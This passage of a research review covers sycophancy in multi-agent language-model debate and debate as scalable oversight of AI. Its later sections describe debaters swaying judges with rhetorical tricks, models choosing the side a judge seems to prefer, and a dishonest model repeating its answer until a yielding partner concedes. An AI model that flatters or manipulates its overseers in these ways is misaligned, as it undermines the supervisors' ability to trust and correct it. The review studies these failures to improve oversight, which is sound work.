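Later work suggests that instructions about tone affect how much agents say they agree more than which answers they choose. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. At each turn, a model was instructed to seek common ground, stay neutral or challenge the other's position. Models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. But in two-member debates, models switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns.

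Those switching rates combine all three tones, so they cannot show whether friendly instructions caused more switching than hostile ones. But they limit how large the effect could be. If the three tones were equally common and every switch happened under one of them, the rate under that tone would be at most about 16%.

Models that said they agreed with a peer sometimes did change their position. When a peer had mildly disagreed with a model and the model replied with strong agreement, it switched in 55% of cases in groups that mixed model families and in every case in the other groups. Models might hold opinions more firmly than uncertain facts, so these rates may not apply to exam questions.

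A trading simulation gave a similar result. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, had agents propose stock portfolios, criticize each other's proposals and revise their own. A controller adjusted how combative the criticism was, but this had minimal practical effect. The portfolios converged most at the first revision, before the controller could respond. Strongly worded prompts against convergence did not prevent it either. In one five-round debate, the agents began with 10% to 50% of their money in cash and ended with 55% to 61%.

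A strict limit on revisions worked better than softer reminders, which had no measurable effect. When the revised portfolios became too similar, the system made the agents revise again and told them to change their portfolios by at most 10%. Across 35 market scenarios, this raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14 (p = 0.028).

The gain shrank to 0.04 (p = 0.53) when Huang and colleagues added a third agent, so the result is fragile. It also does not transfer directly to multiple-choice questions, because an agent cannot change 10% of its answer. The nearest equivalent is a rule about when an agent may change its answer.

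### Hiding who wrote which answer

A standard debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the rest as other agents' answers. Choi and colleagues replaced those labels with "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" for the agent's own answer and its peer's, shuffled the order and left the rest of the request unchanged. The change needs no training or extra model calls.

When two copies of one model disagree, either copy could have given either answer. Without labels showing who gave each answer, an agent should therefore be about as likely, on average, to adopt its peer's answer as to keep its own. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical exam questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Hiding the labels changed these figures to 51.2% and 48.8%. Labels made agents more likely to adopt their peers' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and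 test. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which leaned towards its own answers.

In one debate, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B correctly attributed an infant's diarrhea to a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. With labels, it worked through the question again, ruled out fructose intolerance and reached the same diagnosis, but then answered "fructose intolerance", citing the other agent's opinion. Without labels, it compared the two arguments and kept the right answer.

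Hiding the labels also kept agents from abandoning right answers more than it kept them from correcting wrong ones. On the medical questions, the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B gave up a right answer when its peer was wrong fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer when its peer was right fell by only 14.9%. This was one of the more favorable cases, but most combinations of model and test showed the same pattern.

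Even so, the groups' accuracy stayed largely unchanged. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the martingale argument, which still applies without labels. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the argument implies both rates should have fallen by about the same proportion. Another likely reason is that the rates cover only disagreements in which one agent is right, and these may be a small share of all questions. The majority vote may also have been right already in many of them.

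Hiding names doesn't stop agents from being persuaded by bad arguments that sound convincing. Choi and colleagues looked at five cases in which a Llama agent kept a right answer when the responses were labeled but switched to a wrong one when the labels were removed. In four of them, the agent had weighed the responses evenly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Anonymity could also hide useful information about who is an expert. In a test with role-playing agents, it reduced agreement with both a "doctor" and a general "assistant" by a third. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant, so the test does not show what would happen with a real expert in the group.

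### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

The opposite approach is to give agents more information about their peers. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues tested this with six Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters in *Too Polite to Disagree* (2026). They first measured how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer, then ranked the models and labelled each from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". In the main experiment, a user stated a wrong answer to a new question, and each model judged whether the user was correct. The models then saw their peers' labels and one-word verdicts, and could change their own verdicts over several rounds.

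The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points on the original five subjects, and by about 14 points on 15 new subjects. The smallest Llama model improved most, by 22%.

But the user was always wrong, so anything that made the models more likely to answer "incorrect" would have raised accuracy. The prompt with the labels included a statement that sycophantic agents had endorsed users' incorrect answers in the past, which may itself have made the models more likely to reject the user's answer. Kasprova and colleagues checked this with randomly assigned labels, which generally reduced sycophancy less than the real ones. The real labels seem to have carried some useful information, but the wording may account for part of the gain. A test in which the user is sometimes right would show whether the models had become more accurate or just more likely to disagree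 with the user.

The labels also describe deference to a user, not to other agents. The models exchanged single words without arguments, so they had little besides reputation to judge each other by. Labels may matter less in a debate where agents can read each other's reasoning.

Whether to hide the agents' identities probably depends on which models are in the group. When all the agents are copies of one model, knowing who wrote an answer doesn't help judge its quality, so hiding identities loses no useful information. When the models differ in reliability, a tested measure of that reliability could be worth showing.

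### Requiring a ground for every claim

A debate can also demand more from an agent before it agrees. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, used a fixed format for medical questions:

1. In Round 0, each agent states specific, checkable claims and supports each with a named ground, such as a medical fact, a mechanism or a guideline.
2. After reading the others' answers, it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim and gives a one-sentence reason. To disagree, it must offer a ground of its own.
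3. It may change its answer only if another agent has a more compelling ground or if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

"Peacemaker or Troublemaker" tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on two sets of about 500 questions. In ordinary debate, agents that agreed on an answer gave less similar reasons after the exchange than before it. With the new format, the similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.91 on one set and from 0.77 to 0.91 on the other, where 1 means identical.

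Wang and Yang also examined the 50 correctly answered questions in each set where the agents' reasoning matched least. In ordinary debate, an agent adopted the majority answer without giving any reasoning on 11 of these questions in one set and 15 in the other. With the new format, there were no such cases.

That last result is almost automatic because the format requires reasons. It does not show that the reasons came before the agreement, and Batra and colleagues found that models often settle on a new answer before they write any argument for it.

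The format did not improve accuracy either. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate on both sets with Qwen, and 6.0 points lower on 100 questions with Llama 3.3-70B. None of the three drops was statistically significant.

The format most clearly helps people who read the transcript. Among the 50 least-aligned cases, the number in which agents relied on conflicting facts rose from 2 to 12 on one set and from 1 to 15 on the other. Wang and Yang explain the increase by saying that the format exposes contradictions that vague text would hide. The format made the agents' output only about 9% longer.

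### Rewriting prompts during the debate

In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) proposed changing the prompts during a debate. They argue that sycophancy harms reliability and also wastes computation, because agents that echo each other need more rounds to reach consensus. Triggers determine when their system intervenes, and it targets both ambiguous prompts and agents copying each other.

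Intervening only when something goes wrong leaves alone the debates that are going well, but it is difficult to recognize sycophancy from the transcript. A clearer question would also help an agent working alone, so a fair test of the rewritten prompt would include giving it to agents that cannot see each other's answers.

### An order of steps

1. Compare the debate with a Round 0 vote and with private self-correction, which beat debate in every test by Bertalanič and Fortuna.
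2. With only two agents, add a judge to break ties, which raised accuracy for every pair that Yao and colleagues tested. The judge's level of agreeableness needs no tuning.
3. Ask debaters to put accuracy first, and never make all of them agreeable. Search for a better mix only if there are separate questions on which to test the winner.
4. If the agents are copies of one model, hide who wrote each answer. This protects right answers at no extra cost, though it may not raise the group's accuracy.
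5. Start with two rounds, since accuracy fell between two and five rounds in *Debate or Vote*. Do not cancel debates just to avoid collapses, since Li and colleagues found that this loses even more corrections.
6. If people will read the transcripts, require a ground for every claim, and check that accuracy does not fall as it did in Wang and Yang's tests.
7. Add reliability labels only when the models differ, and test them on cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

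## What the results mean for supervising AI by debate

The debates described so far were meant to produce better answers. AI safety researchers also study debate as a method of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, training models on this game should make them honest.

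One of their examples shows why the judge needs the debaters to disagree. A debater states how many prime numbers there are below an enormous limit, a count the judge could never check, and also gives a count for each half of the range. The opponent points to the half with the false count, the debater splits that half again, and so on until they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. If the opponent had agreed at the start, the judge would have had nothing to test.

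Irving and colleagues propose debates in which a debater that switches its argument loses. They admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other, but they wanted each side to make the best case it could. In the debates run by Yao and colleagues, the agents were supposed to learn from each other. The main failure in that study, agents collapsing into agreement, therefore doesn't carry over directly to debates where the debaters cannot concede.

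Some forms of deference do carry over to supervision by debate. The original rules let both debaters give the same answer at the start, so two models with the same blind spot may never disagree. Many later experiments prevent this by assigning the debaters opposing answers. Even then, the judge may defer to a debater, or the debaters may say what they think the judge wants to hear.

### What the study's judge can show

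Yao and colleagues describe a sycophantic judge as one that echoes polished or confident answers even when they contain serious errors. Such a judge would be a danger in oversight, but their experiments provide little evidence about this, because the judge was about as strong as the debaters, had the same information and could not reject both of their answers.

The higher accuracy with a judge therefore shows that a model can help settle disagreements between models as capable as itself. The finding that the judge's sycophancy level has little effect is also limited to such judges. A judge that cannot solve the problem itself has more reason to defer to the debaters and is less able to notice when deferring is a mistake.

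### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that were weaker than the debaters. A model called the proposer solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, in the role of critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. Neither the proposer nor the critic could change sides afterwards. The judge then ruled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

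The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
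| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's view instead of checking it. Because neither condition held in these pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

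In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving flawed work teaches a model to produce more of it.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In those three pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique therefore seems enough for judging one answer, though Elasky and colleagues did not test whether longer debates are more useful for training.

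The critic largely determined how well the judge could do. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B raised the judge's score from 69.2 to 80.5 without a critic, but only from 83.3 to 83.7 with one. A critic that defers could therefore do a lot of damage. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing objections. They may have just missed the errors, but the judge still receives no objection to a wrong answer, as happens when a sycophantic debater gives in.

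### Swaying the judge

Assigning opposite sides guarantees the judge hears an objection, but the judge may still be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a claim placed early to anchor the reader's judgment. Taken together, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

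Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, two with the truthful side first and two with it second, so differences in the stories' difficulty may explain part of this gap.

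Debaters can also adapt to the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the views of four models on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and then asked each model to choose a side to defend. The models rarely chose to argue against their recorded view when they knew nothing about the judge, but made that choice much more often after reading a description of a judge likely to hold the opposite view (p < 0.0001).

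The prompt told the models to convince the judge, so they may have chosen the judge's side as a tactic rather than out of sycophancy. In either case, a supervisor cannot treat a debater's choice of side as its honest opinion. If both debaters choose the side the judge seems to prefer, neither argues the opposing case. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot measure how much this would reduce a judge's accuracy.

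Encouragingly, models were more persuasive when they defended their own recorded views, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge in these debates had no assigned views, so the result doesn't show that honest debaters would beat flattering ones when the judge is biased.

### Letting the debaters concede

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let stronger models change their minds before a weaker judge decided. They collected 620 questions from three expert-level tests on which two models, called advisers here, disagreed and exactly one was right. The procedure has four steps:

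1. Each adviser reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every conflict between the two and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree, or after five turns.
4. The judge accepts the shared answer or overrides it. If the advisers still disagree, the judge decides between them or rejects both.

In the fixed-position debates used for comparison, the advisers defended their first answers for five rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged across the three tests and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

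| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Fixed-position debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Discussion with concessions | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Fixed-position debate did no better than picking randomly between the two answers, which would have scored 50%. Letting the advisers concede raised accuracy by 12.9 points. Always taking the stronger adviser's answer would have scored even higher, without any discussion or judge, but a supervisor could do this only if it already knew which adviser was stronger.

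Concessions beat the stronger adviser only with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. This is probably due to how often each model gave up right and wrong answers. The rates below are calculated from the shares of each kind of move that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
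| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up its answer nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its concessions about which answer was correct. Kimi's concessions were much more informative. Comparing how often a model gives up right answers with how often it gives up wrong ones is a better test of sycophancy than the negative agreement rate alone.

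The discussions did more than let the stronger adviser win. When Jiang and colleagues dropped questions at random until each adviser was right about half the time, discussion with concessions averaged about 59% and fixed-position debate about 42%. Discussion with concessions did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, almost never corrected errors that the advisers shared. It accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, although its instructions allowed it to override them. Its reported accuracy implies that more than 200 of those answers were wrong. The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Claude was right on 56 of the 88 questions before the discussion, but the judge's final verdict was right on only 34.

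Accepting the advisers' answer still made sense for this judge, because it got only about one question in five right on its own. Telling it to be more independent would not help unless it could also recognize when the agreed answer was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also tested prompts for and against sycophancy on 126 science questions, changing one adviser at a time. The number of correct verdicts ranged only from 84 to 86. Yao and colleagues likewise found that most sycophancy settings had small effects, but Jiang and colleagues' experiment is not a good test of yielding. The sycophantic prompt told the adviser to flatter the other and avoid contradicting it, but also to get the other to adopt its position. The advisers also nearly always reached agreement, so a prompt could hardly make agreement more common.

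### Choosing between concession and opposition

When one adviser concedes, a weak judge no longer has to make a decision it may be unable to make. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, debate that allowed concession beat fixed-position debate by an average of 6.3 points when the judge was weakest. Fixed-position debate did better with the two stronger levels of judge, by 3.7 and 2.8 points, because a judge that can follow the arguments benefits from hearing both sides.

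Fixed opposition also keeps the disagreement visible, which matters most if one of the models might be dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and argue that dishonesty would harm both designs about equally. Their results give some reason to doubt that the harm would be equal. A dishonest model paired with one that yields as easily as GPT-4o might only have to repeat its answer until its partner gave in. The judge would then see two advisers in agreement, whereas in a fixed-position debate the honest model would still be objecting at the end.

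The single independent critique tested by Elasky and colleagues is a good starting point for a judge that can check specific claims. It takes less compute than a full debate and leaves out the rounds in which debaters might give in to each other. They recommend first testing whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the unaided judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

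If the judge is too weak to settle disagreements reliably, letting the advisers concede is better than asking the judge to referee, provided that they give up wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. The supervisor should keep the advisers' first answers and have someone able to check them review a sample of the questions on which the advisers first disagreed, including those on which they later agreed. The supervisor can also show the judge some answers that the advisers agreed on but that are known to be wrong, and count how many the judge rejects.
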